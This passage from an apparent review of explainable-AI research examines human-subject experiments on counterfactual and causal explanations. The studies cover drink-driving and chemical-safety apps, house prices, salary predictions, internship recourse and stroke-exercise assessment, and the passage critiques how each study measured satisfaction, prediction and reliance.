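The design of the game gives some support to the second reason. Each new round started with all the plants at zero, but the screen still showed the player's choice from the round before. In the invented example, a player in the nearest group could copy that choice and had to remember only to add one leaf of plant 4, while a player in the data-typical group had to remember changes to four plants. This would explain why the nearest group fed the aliens better without knowing more about the rule or liking the feedback more.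 Researchers could test this by leaving the counterfactual on the screen during the next round. If the gap between the groups disappeared, memory would be a better explanation than plausibility.

### Why the results need not conflict

The two experiments measured different things, although they seem to disagree about whether a small change or a typical example serves people better. The Dublin experiment examined the counterfactuals that students drew, while the Alien Zoo experiment measured how well players did after receiving counterfactuals.

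The participants also differed in what they knew. Everyone has seen thousands of 5s. According to norm theory, a badly written 5 brings well-written ones to mind, and the students could aim for those when they drew. The players had never seen an alien diet, so they had no examples to recall. Kuhl and colleagues say that any counterfactual is equally likely to a novice at the start of the game. A player's only reference point was their own last choice, and the distance to the nearest counterfactual is measured from that same choice.

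The Alien Zoo has another weakness as a test of typical examples. Its training data was a random sample of all possible plant combinations, each equally common, so a diet in the data was no more normal than one the sample happened to leave out. Even a player with years of experience in this zoo could not have recognised the data-typical diets as typical. The condition made the counterfactuals more distant without making them more familiar, so the experiment could measure only the disadvantages of data-typicality. In real loan applications, some combinations of income and loan amount are common and others almost unknown, so the same condition might help.

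Both studies show that a computed score can miss what matters to people. The local outlier factor gave its highest score to Revise, and the condition that Kuhl and colleagues call "computational plausibility" did not measurably improve players' ratings of the feedback. The game is not enough to conclude that people generally find nearest counterfactuals more believable, nor are the drawings enough to conclude this about typical ones.

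### Choosing between two loan explanations

Unlike both groups of participants, a loan applicant receives counterfactuals about something he already understands. There is less evidence about people in this position. Delaney and colleagues report that people rated counterfactuals from Förster and colleagues' method as more typical, realistic and suitable than those from Wachter and colleagues' method. This favours typicality over nearness, although Förster and colleagues were testing their own method.

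*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* reports a pilot study in which nearness did somewhat better. Twenty people recruited online each read about 20 refused loan applications. For each one, they chose the more acceptable of two sets of changes that would have led to approval. One set was nearer to the original application by the ordinary measure, which adds up the changes after dividing each by the feature's range. The other was nearer after weighting each feature by how hard the researchers thought it was to change.

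People chose the option that was nearer by the ordinary measure about 63% of the time, more often than the 50% expected by chance. The researchers still present this as a failure of the measure, since it gets more than a third of the choices wrong. Their own weights predicted 36% of the choices, which is worse than chance. People disagreed about what is hard to change. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

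The comparison also covered only fairly sensible options, because the researchers had considered just the 15 nearest counterfactuals for each application and removed those with implausible changes, such as a lower income. This excluded many of the explanations that make people doubt the value of nearness. The researchers mention a 2024 study by Tominaga and colleagues that found no correlation between how near a counterfactual was and how willing people were to accept it.

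After a larger study, the researchers combined their hypotheses about personal limits and weights into a two-stage model. In this model, a person first rejects any explanation that exceeds one of their limits, then picks the remaining one with the smallest weighted change. The model predicted people's choices with 84% accuracy. It has an advantage over the ordinary measure because the researchers estimated each person's weights from that person's own choices. Still, the result suggests that people may care about nearness after all, as long as the distance reflects their own circumstances.

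People chose the change they would rather make, and they were told that either one would lead to approval. An applicant might well prefer "if you had asked for 20,000 euros" to "if you had earned 45,000 euros" because asking for less is easier, but still doubt that the lender would have approved the smaller loan.

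## Explanations people find helpful and explanations that help them predict

People can like an explanation of an AI decision without getting better at predicting the AI's decisions. Researchers measure how much people like explanations with rating scales, and measure prediction through simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's decisions on new inputs after reading its explanations. A series of experiments from Dublin used both measures on the same participants and found that counterfactual explanations can do better on the ratings than on the predictions.

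### A drink-driving app

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, showed 127 people the decisions of a simulated app called SafeLimit, which judges whether someone has drunk too much to drive legally. The app considers the person's weight, gender, units of alcohol, length of drinking and whether their stomach is full or empty. It relies on the Widmark formula, which in its basic form estimates blood alcohol content as

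$$\mathrm{BAC}=100\cdot\frac{A}{r\,W}-\beta t$$

Here $A$ is the alcohol in grams, $W$ is body weight in grams and $t$ is the time in hours since drinking began. The factor $r$ allows for how alcohol spreads through the body and is typically 0.68 for men and 0.55 for women. The body removes alcohol at a rate $\beta$ of about 0.015 percentage points an hour.

The study's materials describe Sarah, who weighs 64 kg and has drunk four units over 90 minutes. If a unit contains 10 grams of alcohol and we ignore the contents of her stomach, the formula gives a blood alcohol level of 0.091%, which is over the 0.08% limit. With three units, her level would have been 0.063%.

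Participants first judged 40 people like Sarah and saw the app's answer after each one. The counterfactual group also read that Sarah would have been under the limit if she had drunk three units instead of four. The causal group read that she was over the limit because she drank four units, and a control group read only that she was over the limit. Everyone then judged 40 new people without feedback or explanations. At the end they filled in two questionnaires, on their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app.

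| | Counterfactual | Causal | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 27.83 | 22.79 | 25.86 |
| Trust in the app (8 to 40) | 26.15 | 20.21 | 23.12 |

Out of 80 predictions, the counterfactual group got about 51 right, the causal group 49 and the control group 47, compared with 40 expected from guessing. The counterfactual group did significantly better than the control group (p = .003), but the causal group did not differ significantly from either. The ratings differed much more. People who read counterfactual explanations rated their satisfaction 0.76 standard deviations higher than people who read causal ones, and their trust in the app 0.88 standard deviations higher. Warren and colleagues call this a dissociation between subjective and objective measures, and they worry that some explanations may make people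 feel better about a system without giving them any insight into it.

This experiment alone is weak evidence that counterfactual explanations are no better than causal ones at helping people predict. Each group had just over 40 people, so the true difference could plausibly range from about 1 point in favour of causal explanations to 6 points in favour of counterfactual ones. *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis, covers this experiment and two later ones, with 136 and 211 participants. It concludes that counterfactual explanations improve people's understanding slightly more than causal ones do.

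The control group read no explanations, yet their satisfaction was not significantly different from that of either other group. So the gap between counterfactual and causal explanations may be due as much to people disliking the causal ones as to their liking the counterfactual ones. Warren and colleagues suggest this is because the causal explanations gave people no new information. The table of details already showed that Sarah drank four units, so "because she drank 4 units" added nothing, whereas the counterfactual explanation added that three units would have been all right. If people preferred the counterfactual explanation for this extra information, its "if" form may not have mattered.

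### Gender and units drunk

The same experiment compared categorical features, such as gender and a full or empty stomach, with continuous ones, such as weight, units and drinking time. Each phase had 40 cases, eight for each feature, and in the second phase participants were told which feature to consider.

People were most accurate on the gender cases. In the second phase, their accuracy on these was 0.96 standard deviations higher than on the weight or time cases and 0.78 higher than on the units cases. Practice also improved their accuracy for gender and stomach fullness, but not measurably for the three continuous features. Warren and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the features. Drinking time had 60 values in the materials and weight had 36, but units had only four, and people were more accurate on units than on weight or time. The researchers recommend that algorithms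 favour categorical features when the outcome would be the same.

Warren and colleagues state in their abstract that people more readily understand *explanations* that refer to categorical features. Their results don't show this, because the pattern did not differ significantly between the three groups, one of which received no explanations. They accept that the improvement seems to have come from experience with the cases.

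The categorical cases may also have been easy because of how they were chosen. A gender case was included only if changing the person's gender would move that person across the limit. In the Widmark formula, a woman always has a higher blood alcohol content than a man who is otherwise the same, so every woman in the gender cases must have been over the limit and every man under it. Likewise, everyone with an empty stomach in the stomach cases was over and everyone with a full one was under. A participant who noticed this could have got all of these cases right without knowing how the app combines its five features. This shortcut didn't work for units, because four units put Sarah over the limit but would leave her under it, at 0.069%, if she were a man.

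In any case, a categorical feature needn't make an explanation credible, as the landline example shows.

### Predicting the app and deciding for oneself

Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, extended the work on the drink-driving app with four experiments. They asked for a rating after every explanation, in case a questionnaire at the end was not sensitive enough. They also removed the numbers from the explanations. The counterfactual version became that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and the causal version became that she was under the limit because she drank few units. Removing the numbers made the information in the two versions more similar.

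Half of the participants saw SafeLimit, which deals with alcohol, a subject the researchers assumed most people know something about. The other half saw ChemSafe, which judges whether a chemical is safe to handle. The researchers made ChemSafe by relabelling the alcohol cases: weight became an "occupational exposure limit", units of alcohol became pH, and a full or empty stomach became a "PNEC rating" of EC50 or EC10. The values and the logic stayed the same, but few people could have known what to expect.

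Each participant read 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated their agreement with "This explanation was helpful" from 1 to 5. They then saw 16 new cases with no decision or explanation. In two experiments they predicted what the app would decide. In the other two they imagined that the details were their own and said whether they would be willing to drive, or to handle the chemical. "Accuracy" in every experiment means agreement with the app.

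| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3a | Experiment 3b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 177 | 173 | 184 | 186 |
| The app's decisions | Correct | Correct | All wrong | All wrong |
| Task | Predict the app | Decide for oneself | Predict the app | Decide for oneself |
| Explanation rated more helpful | Counterfactual | Counterfactual, but p = .068 | Neither | Neither |
| Explanation giving higher accuracy | Neither | Counterfactual | Neither | Neither |
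| Accuracy with alcohol | 66% | 63% | 42% | 43% |
| Accuracy with chemicals | 56% | 57% | 52% | 53% |

Experiment 1 showed the same gap between helpfulness and prediction more clearly. Participants rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful (F(1, 173) = 22.04, p < .001), a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Their predictions were equally accurate with either kind of explanation (F = 0.14, p = .71), and they were equally confident. With nearly 90 people reading each kind, a true difference in accuracy of more than about a third of a standard deviation is unlikely. The result was the same for alcohol and for chemicals, so it doesn't depend on knowing the subject.

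Celar and Byrne think people rate counterfactual explanations higher because these make them think of both the real case and the imagined one, as in the eye-tracking experiment with the roses and lilies. They suspected that the extra information is most useful for planning one's own actions, since most everyday counterfactual thoughts are about one's own life, so in Experiment 2 they asked people to decide for themselves.

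Experiment 2 did not show this dissociation. People who had read counterfactual explanations made decisions that agreed with the app more often than people who had read causal ones (F(1, 169) = 4.61). But the effect was small, and the difference between the two experiments could be due to chance. The preference for counterfactual explanations was weaker than in Experiment 1, at about 0.3 standard deviations, although the first half of both experiments was the same.

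The results also depended on whether the new case was under or over the limit. When it was under, so that the app would have cleared the person to drive, the counterfactual group agreed with the app about 15 percentage points more often than the causal group. When it was over, the counterfactual group agreed about 8 points less often. Celar and Byrne suggest that people learn most from explanations that include the bad outcome. Counterfactual explanations include it when the real outcome was good ("would have been over the limit if..."), and causal explanations include it when the real outcome was bad.

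More simply, the counterfactual explanations may have changed how willing people were to drive rather than what they understood. Agreeing with the app more often about safe cases and less often about unsafe ones means saying "I would drive" more often in both. Participants as a whole were more accurate about unsafe cases than safe ones, so they leaned towards caution. If an overcautious group becomes slightly more willing to drive, its agreement with the app can rise even if it has learned nothing. The extra mistakes would also be dangerous, because people would be choosing to drive when it was unsafe. The study excluded 49 people with strong views about drinking and driving or handling chemicals, so its sample may have been more open to persuasion than the public.

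### When the app is wrong

In Experiments 3a and 3b, Celar and Byrne reversed every decision and every explanation. The app cleared people who were over the limit, and an explanation might be that someone would have been over the limit if they had drunk *less*. All the cases were close to the limit, so the reversed decisions were less absurd than they sound.

Participants found these explanations much less helpful when they were about alcohol than when they were about chemicals. The difference was about 1.4 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.6 in the other, by far the largest effects on helpfulness in the paper. Whether an explanation fitted what people knew about drinking mattered much more than whether it began with "if" or "because". Participants also no longer preferred counterfactual explanations when the topic was alcohol.

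The participants barely learned to predict the faulty app. Their accuracy with alcohol was 42%, so in 58% of cases they gave the answer that was correct by the Widmark formula, even though they had just seen the app give the opposite answer 16 times in a row. They were also more confident about alcohol than about chemicals. With chemicals, where they had no prior knowledge to use, their accuracy was close to chance.

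These explanations were true of the app. If an app gets its decisions the wrong way round, drinking less really would put someone over its limit. A reader who accepted that and reversed their own judgement each time would have agreed with the app more often. People evidently didn't do this. They may not have believed the explanations, or they may have believed them but taken the 16 decisions for mistakes that the app would not repeat. Celar and Byrne lean towards the second, and write that users may assume an AI system is trying to reach the correct decision and able to. Because the decisions and the explanations were always wrong together, the experiments can't show which of them put people off. The researchers suggest that future work pair wrong decisions with correct explanations, which would help to separate the two.

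### House prices and ranges

In the Dublin experiments, each explanation was a short sentence about one feature. Röber and colleagues compared more detailed explanations of a different task, estimating the prices of Dutch houses from ten features such as living area, year of construction and number of bathrooms. They randomly assigned 236 people to one of four groups:

- no explanation
- feature importance scores, which show how much each feature contributed to the AI's estimate
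- a point counterfactual, which gives single altered values that would lower the estimate by 50,000 euros
- an interval counterfactual, which gives a range for each altered value instead.

Participants completed three rounds. In the first, they saw 20 houses with the AI's estimate and the explanation, and guessed the true price. In the second, they saw 20 houses without the estimate or explanation, and guessed both the true price and the AI's estimate. In the third, they decided for each of 30 houses whether to let the AI estimate the price or to do it themselves. Good estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. The researchers hid three of the ten features for half of these 30 houses.

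| Compared with no explanation | Feature importance | Point | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in guessing the price, AI's estimate shown | −0.10 (p = .163) | −0.12 (p = .079) | −0.16 (p < .05) |
| Error in guessing the AI's estimate | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Choosing the AI, all features shown | No difference | No difference | More often (p < .01) |
| Choosing the AI, three features hidden | No difference | No difference | No difference |

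The errors in the first row are in standard deviations, after a transformation to make their distribution closer to a bell curve. "No difference" means no statistically significant difference.

The paper reports no significant difference between any two types of explanation, although its abstract claims that interval explanations were clearly superior to the other types. Only the intervals did better than no explanation, and the point counterfactuals did nearly as well (−0.16 against −0.12).

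It is also doubtful that the first round measured understanding of the AI. Participants could see the AI's estimate while they guessed the true price, and the third round showed that people tended to make larger errors on their own than when they let the AI decide. Someone who trusted the AI and copied its estimate would have done well without understanding the AI. The second round tested simulatability by asking people to predict the AI's estimate, and no explanation helped them do so.

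Röber and colleagues measured trust by what people did rather than what they said. When all the features were visible, the interval group chose the AI more often, with an estimated log-odds coefficient of 3.99, which multiplies the odds of choosing the AI by about 54. That figure compares people with the same underlying inclination to use the AI, so the gap between the group averages would normally be much smaller. When features were missing, every group left most of the houses to the AI, and the explanations made no measurable difference. Interval explanations thus made people rely on the AI more without making them any better at predicting it.

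This seems to conflict with the loan study by VanNostrand and colleagues, in which ranges helped people predict decisions, but the tasks may account for the difference. VanNostrand and colleagues expected ranges to help partly because a reader can check whether an application falls inside the range. Röber's participants saw no explanation while predicting the AI's estimate for a new house, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier explanations.

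### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can also make people feel they understand an AI system better without helping them predict its decisions. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and others with a simulated app that advises on insulin doses. People who read contrastive rules rated their understanding of the app higher than people who read no explanations did, but they were no better at predicting its advice.

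Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, found something similar with 64 people who explored counterfactual explanations on a computer. One group could choose which features the explanations were allowed to change and how much weight each had. The computer varied these settings at random for a second group and kept them fixed for a third. People with the fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, but the three groups did not differ detectably on tests of understanding. With only about 21 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

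In the loan study by VanNostrand and colleagues, however, people who felt that they understood the system scored higher on questions about it, as did people who were more confident in their answers. This is compatible with the dissociation between ratings and scores. Within a group, the people who learn more may well notice that they have, but a type of explanation can still raise everyone's ratings without raising anyone's score, as seems to have happened in Experiment 1.

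### What "helpful" leaves out

Celar and Byrne did not ask participants in any of their four experiments whether they believed the explanations. A person might call an explanation helpful because it was clear, because it contained new information, or because they expected it to help in the prediction task they knew was coming. Domnich and colleagues' trust scale is closer to a measure of credibility, since participants used it to judge whether the suggested changes would bring about the outcome.

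People probably have to believe an explanation at least partly to find it helpful, and the low ratings for the reversed alcohol explanations fit this. But they can also give a low rating to an explanation they believe. Nobody would doubt that Sarah was over the limit because she drank four units, yet people were less satisfied with causal explanations like this one than with counterfactual ones. So the higher ratings for counterfactual explanations are not evidence that people find them more credible than causal ones.

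With chemicals, people could judge only whether an explanation sounded sensible and fitted the other cases, so the researchers would have learned little more even by asking them directly whether they believed it.

### Is prediction a fair test?

Predictions have an advantage over ratings because they have right and wrong answers. Researchers also use them to test the explanations that language models give of their own decisions. But a low score on prediction can have causes other than a failure to understand.

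The drink-driving cases were difficult because Celar and Byrne used only people with a blood alcohol content between 0.06% and 0.09%, all close to the limit. A participant could learn exactly which features the app uses, and the direction of each one's effect, and still be unable to do the sum in their head. Accuracies of 56% to 66% may therefore understate what people had learned. Cases far from the limit would be easier, but many participants could get those right from general knowledge alone.

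Predicting decisions about other people also requires information that a counterfactual explanation doesn't provide. Suppose the invented lender refuses an applicant with an income of 30,000 euros and tells him that a request for 20,000 would have succeeded. He can't infer from this whether the lender would approve a loan of 30,000 euros for his sister, who earns 40,000. He does learn what would happen if he applied again for 20,000, which may be all he wants to know. A fairer test would be whether he can predict the lender's decisions about slightly different versions of his own application.

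Dai (2025), in *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, reports that people's accuracy with a mock AI app depended on whether they reasoned from causes to effects or from effects to causes. People reason from causes to effects when they predict whether someone is over the limit, and from effects to causes when they work out how much someone must have drunk, given that the app put them over the limit. An experiment that tests only predictions can miss how an explanation affects reasoning from effects to causes.

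People can also predict correctly for reasons that have little to do with how the model works, as they could have done with the gender cases. And they can understand an explanation but not use it, because they don't believe it or don't expect the model to behave the same way again. This may have happened with the participants who saw the reversed alcohol app, and their scores look the same as those of people who had not understood. To help separate disbelief from misunderstanding, researchers could ask participants after each explanation whether the app really would have changed its decision, and then have them predict the decision for that same altered case.

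## What people believe and do after accepting an explanation

Someone who accepts a counterfactual explanation may draw further conclusions from it, follow the AI's advice or change their plans. Researchers have studied these effects using salary predictions, an imaginary epidemic, rejected internship applications and stroke patients' exercises. Their results also give some idea of whether people respond to the truth of an explanation or only to its wording.

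### True of the model, false of the world

A counterfactual explanation can be true of a model while suggesting something false about the world. With a loan, this often makes no practical difference, because the applicant wants the model to change its decision. If the invented lender's model gives points for a landline, an applicant who orders one will get the loan, even if having a landline doesn't help people repay. But some models only predict a fact about a person, such as their salary. Changing the input then changes the prediction but may not change the salary.

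Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 out of 1,000 employees have a high salary. Of these, 60 rent a penthouse, as do 8 of the other 800. A model that predicts a high salary for anyone who rents a penthouse will usually be right about them:

$$P(\text{high salary}\mid\text{penthouse})=\frac{60}{68}\approx 0.88$$

"If you had rented a penthouse, the model would have predicted a high salary" is therefore valid. But people rent penthouses because they earn a lot, not the other way round. If someone made a randomly chosen employee rent one, which statisticians write as "do", the chance that this employee had a high salary would be the same as before:

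$$P(\text{high salary}\mid do(\text{penthouse}))=\frac{200}{1000}=0.20$$

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) tested whether people confuse the two. They asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to imagine that a friend, Tom, had asked them for advice on getting a higher salary. A control group heard nothing about AI. A second group read that an AI system had used nine factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, for example that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

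Tešić and Hahn chose factors that probably relate to salary in different ways. A person's education and whether they work in the private or public sector probably affect their salary. Having an office plant or a smart watch probably doesn't. Expensive clothes and penthouses are more likely to result from a high salary than to cause one.

For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 whether they would expect employees with that factor to earn more. They also rated how confident they were and whether they would recommend that Tom acquire it to raise his salary. The recommendation measured whether they believed the factor causes higher pay. Someone who understands the difference between predicting higher pay and causing it should expect penthouse renters to earn more but not advise Tom to rent a penthouse.

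People who had read the explanations gave stronger recommendations than people in either of the other groups (p < .001 for both comparisons). But their expectations about who earns more did not differ significantly from those of people who had seen only the prediction (p = .36). Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed what people thought would raise a salary, but not how well they thought the factors predicted one. The exceptions were education and sector, for which even the control group gave strong recommendations. Overall, the effect was small, with the groups accounting for about 3% of the variation (η² = 0.03).

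Tešić and Hahn invented the AI system and its factors, so the participants could not have been responding to the truth of the explanations. They did not believe everything they read, and their ratings for the office plant stayed low. But a statement about what the system would have predicted was enough to shift their advice about what Tom should do.

The story may have encouraged this, because participants read that they had found the AI system while looking for ways to help Tom, and each explanation then named something he could do. People usually assume that the information they are given is relevant to their question, so some may have taken the explanations as advice. Others may have recommended the plant because it was cheap and harmless, just as raters might call buying one feasible without expecting it to work.

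The experiment also had no group that read causal explanations, such as "The system predicted a low salary because Tom has no office plant." These might have had the same effect, so we can't tell from the results whether the "if" form was responsible. With only about 30 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest change in people's expectations.

### A note about correlation

The second experiment tested a simple remedy, inspired by research on correcting misinformation and on health warnings. Tešić and Hahn recruited 271 people and used the same three groups, but half the participants in each group also read a note. For the group with explanations, it had three parts:

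- AI systems learn correlations in data.
- A factor that goes together with a higher salary does not necessarily cause one.
- The explanations are also about the correlations the system has found, not about what actually causes higher salaries.

The prediction group got the first two parts, and the control group got a general reminder that correlation does not imply causation.

Without the note, people who read explanations again gave the strongest recommendations. Those who read explanations and saw the note gave weaker recommendations than those who read explanations without it (p = .01). Their recommendations no longer differed significantly from those of people who had seen only a prediction. The note made no significant difference in the control or prediction groups.

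The note may not have removed all of the AI's influence. In the second experiment, unlike the first, the control and prediction groups without a note also gave significantly different recommendations (p = .02). Hearing an AI system's prediction therefore seems to affect people's advice even without an explanation, and the note brought the explanation group back only to the level of people who had heard the prediction.

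It is also unclear whether the note helped people tell causes from correlations. Recommendations seem to have been lower for almost all nine factors. If the note lowered ratings for both an office plant, which deserves a lower rating, and a master's degree, which probably doesn't, it may just have made people more cautious about recommending anything. A better test would be whether the note widened the gap between ratings for factors that affect pay and factors that don't.

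Participants were unlikely to overlook the note, because it appeared on its own page and they saw a reminder before answering the questions. A line at the bottom of a bank's letter would get less attention. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to affect people at least as much in subjects they know less about. Here, the explanations raised recommendations even for factors that people thought had little to do with salary, and in an unfamiliar subject, most factors may seem to have little to do with the outcome.

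### Switching to the AI's choice

In the salary experiments, people changed the advice they gave to someone else. Byrne and her colleagues tested whether an explanation would make people abandon a choice they had already made. Each participant read one of two versions of a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes to fight it.

| | Certain option | Risky option |
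|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | A: 200 people are saved | B: a one-third chance that all 600 are saved and a two-thirds chance that nobody is |
| Lives lost | C: 400 people die | D: a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do |

Programmes A and C are the same, and so are B and D. Yet most people choose the certain option when they read about lives saved and the risky option when they read about lives lost. Because this preference is strong, changing it is a demanding test of persuasion. After people had made the typical choice, they learned that an AI system proposed the opposite one, and they could switch to it.

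| Who proposed the opposite choice | Share who switched |
|---|---|
| AI system, no explanation | About a fifth to a quarter |
| AI system, counterfactual explanation | About a third to nearly a half |
| Human expert | About half |

The counterfactual explanation for programme B persuaded people by saying that, in previous cases, the outcome would have been worse if programme A had been chosen. Explanations of how things could have turned out better also persuaded people. A causal explanation, that the outcome in previous cases was good because programme B was chosen, did not seem to persuade them.

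These figures are ranges across several experiments, and Byrne's review lists the full paper as submitted but not yet published. Dai reports five experiments of this kind in a doctoral thesis. Dai links the low rate of switching without an explanation to algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice. A counterfactual explanation seems to have removed much of the gap between the AI and the human expert.

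Byrne suggests that people normally think through only part of the problem. Someone who reads that programme A will save 200 people may not consider that it will also let 400 die. A counterfactual brings the alternative to mind, so the person reconsiders the choice. This would explain why the causal version had less effect.

But the two explanations also contain different information. A reader learns from the counterfactual one that B did better than A would have, but from the causal one only that B did well. A careful person choosing between A and B therefore has more reason to switch after reading the counterfactual explanation. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the information, researchers could add a causal explanation that makes the same comparison, such as "the outcome was better than with programme A because programme B was chosen".

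The explanation also describes what would have happened if people had acted differently in the past, whereas lenders might explain what the AI system would have recommended if its input had been different. It gives evidence for the advice, but someone could believe all of it without knowing how the system arrived at that advice.

The results also do not show whether people would follow bad advice. All four programmes save 200 people on average (a third of 600), so nobody who switched made a worse choice by that measure. Participants who switched relied on a claim about previous cases, which were imaginary and which they could not check. If they accepted the stated odds, good past results gave them no reason to switch, because the chance of saving everyone was still one in three. The past results were relevant only if they doubted those odds. An experiment in which the AI proposed a programme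 that saves fewer people on average would test whether such a claim can also persuade people to choose a worse option.

### Applying again after a rejection

Applicants who believe a counterfactual explanation often want to act on it. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested how well this works when the algorithm doesn't know about something in the applicant's life. In their example, a letter tells a parent to earn $10,000 more, but the parent can't take on extra shifts because of childcare. The parent might also have got the loan by using less of their credit limit, but the letter doesn't mention this.

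The participants played college career counsellors helping students whom employers had rejected for paid internships. They saw each student's ratings in four skills, from zero to five stars, and a letter explaining the rejection. They chose up to four courses for the student to take over the next three semesters, each of which would add one star to a skill. Their goal was to get the student accepted on reapplying as soon as possible, because the students were struggling to pay their rent. Participants earned a bonus of five cents for a successful plan that took two semesters and one cent for a plan that took three.

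A counterfactual letter showed the star ratings of one version of the application that would have been accepted. The other kind of letter gave reason codes, which lenders already use in credit scoring. Reason codes are a ranked list of the features that counted most, and this letter listed the three most important skills to improve.

A simple model decided the applications by adding up the stars, weighted by 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from the most to the least important skill, so one star in the top skill was worth as much as one star in the second plus one in the third. Neither letter gave these weights, but a ranking at least suggests that improving the second and third skills might make up for a course the student can't take in time.

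The unknown circumstance was the course timetable. Every student had seven combinations of courses that would lead to acceptance. The student could complete any of them in two semesters with the convenient timetable, but only one with the awkward timetable, where following the counterfactual letter took three semesters. Each participant saw both kinds of letter and both timetables.

Upadhyay and colleagues found that one counterfactual had no overall advantage over reason codes. They then tried to improve on the reason codes in two more experiments, first by adding a bar chart of how important each skill was, then by replacing the single counterfactual with two. The three experiments had 100, 100 and 102 participants after exclusions.

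| Compared with reason codes | Accepted | Semesters, convenient timetable | Semesters, awkward timetable | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 78.5% vs 77.2% | 2.00 vs 2.08* | 2.90 vs 2.47* | 74% vs 26%* |
| Bar chart | 81.0% vs 79.2% | 2.09 vs 2.06 | 2.62 vs 2.52* | 76% vs 24%* |
| Two counterfactuals | 88.1% vs 72.3%* | 2.00 vs 2.01 | 2.95 vs 2.36* | 75% vs 25%* |

The second figure in each pair is for reason codes, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. Successful plans took either two or three semesters, so an average of 2.90 means that about 90% of them took three, compared with fewer than half with reason codes.

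Copying a counterfactual letter exactly would have got the student accepted. Participants had some evidence of this, because they learned in two practice tasks whether their plans had succeeded. They were right to believe that the changes in the letter would be enough, but they acted as if those changes were also necessary. When Upadhyay and colleagues asked them how they had chosen the courses, most of those with a counterfactual letter said they had followed it closely, while those with reason codes mentioned time more often. In the third experiment, one participant wrote that the student would risk eviction "no matter what", although a faster plan existed.

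The single counterfactual gave people a plan that was certain to work, yet oddly it did not lead to more acceptances than a ranked list. Some participants put speed first and changed the plan, for instance by adding courses in skills the student was already good at, which may explain some of the failures.

In the third experiment, the choice between the two formats depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a delay. Suppose 100 students face the awkward timetable and the overall acceptance rates apply to them. With two counterfactuals, about 4 would be accepted after two semesters and 84 after three, and 12 would be rejected. With reason codes, about 46 would be accepted after two semesters and 26 after three, and 28 would be rejected. The reason codes are much better for a student who will be evicted after two semesters, while the counterfactuals are better for one who can wait. Upadhyay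 and colleagues give more weight to speed because that is what these students needed.

About three quarters of participants preferred the counterfactual letters, although these led to slower plans when the timetable was awkward. This resembles the gap between ratings and predictions in the drink-driving experiments. But participants saw the two letters without a timetable when they gave their preference, and the timetable was what made reason codes useful. People who preferred counterfactuals liked the exact numbers and thought they made it easier to choose courses. Some who preferred reason codes said that the list felt more like advice and left them more choice.

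When one of the two counterfactuals fitted the timetable and the other didn't, people mostly picked the faster one. Their plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 for reason codes. Showing more counterfactuals would make it more likely that at least one suits the applicant. However, companies may be unwilling to show many, because applicants could use them to work out the decision rule or find superficial changes that produce the decision they want.

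The experiment used a simple model and made-up applications, and the participants were not rejected applicants themselves. Upadhyay and colleagues designed the awkward timetable to conflict with the counterfactual letter, so the results show that such explanations can lead people to make worse plans, but not how often this happens. They argue that real life contains many more circumstances that algorithms don't account for, which is plausible, but a real applicant also knows those circumstances better than a participant who has just read a timetable. A parent would notice at once that extra shifts were impossible, though they still wouldn't learn from the letter what else might work.

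### When the AI's assessment is wrong

People can also rely too much on an AI by agreeing with it when it is wrong. *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee, 2023) describes a study by Lee and Chew in which therapists and laypeople assessed how well stroke patients performed their exercises, with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, both groups relied less on the AI's wrong assessments when they had counterfactual explanations than when they had explanations based on the most important features.

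Suppose a system rates a patient's arm movement as poor and explains that it would have rated the movement as normal if she had raised her hand to shoulder height. A therapist who has just watched her raise it above her head can see that something is wrong with the system's measurements. The therapist can accept that the system would have changed its rating and still reject the rating it gave. An explanation that only identified hand height as the most important feature would have seemed sensible and would not have revealed the problem.

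Under this account, people relied less on wrong advice because they could check the explanation against what they saw, not because they found it less convincing. Comparing the two kinds of explanation can't establish this, because counterfactuals might also have slowed people down and made them think harder about every case. That could have made them doubt correct advice too.

Upadhyay and colleagues found that their participants relied too much on counterfactual explanations, which they describe as a stark contrast to Lee and Chew's results. They attribute the difference to the setting. Relying too much also meant different things in the two studies. In Lee and Chew's stroke study, it meant agreeing with a false assessment, and people had information that could expose the error. In Upadhyay and colleagues' internship study, it meant following a valid plan when a faster one existed. The letter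 was true, so checking its accuracy would not have helped.

The knowledge that lets people catch a mistake can also lead them to disregard explanations altogether. People who saw the faulty drink-driving app, for example, mostly kept to what they already knew about alcohol. Upadhyay and colleagues mention a study by Yacoby and others in which judges assessed the risks of releasing defendants before trial. The judges at first misunderstood the counterfactual explanations, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise. Unlike a therapist, who can check an explanation against a movement she has just seen, a judge cannot observe what a defendant would do after release.

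## Realistic explanations that misreport the model

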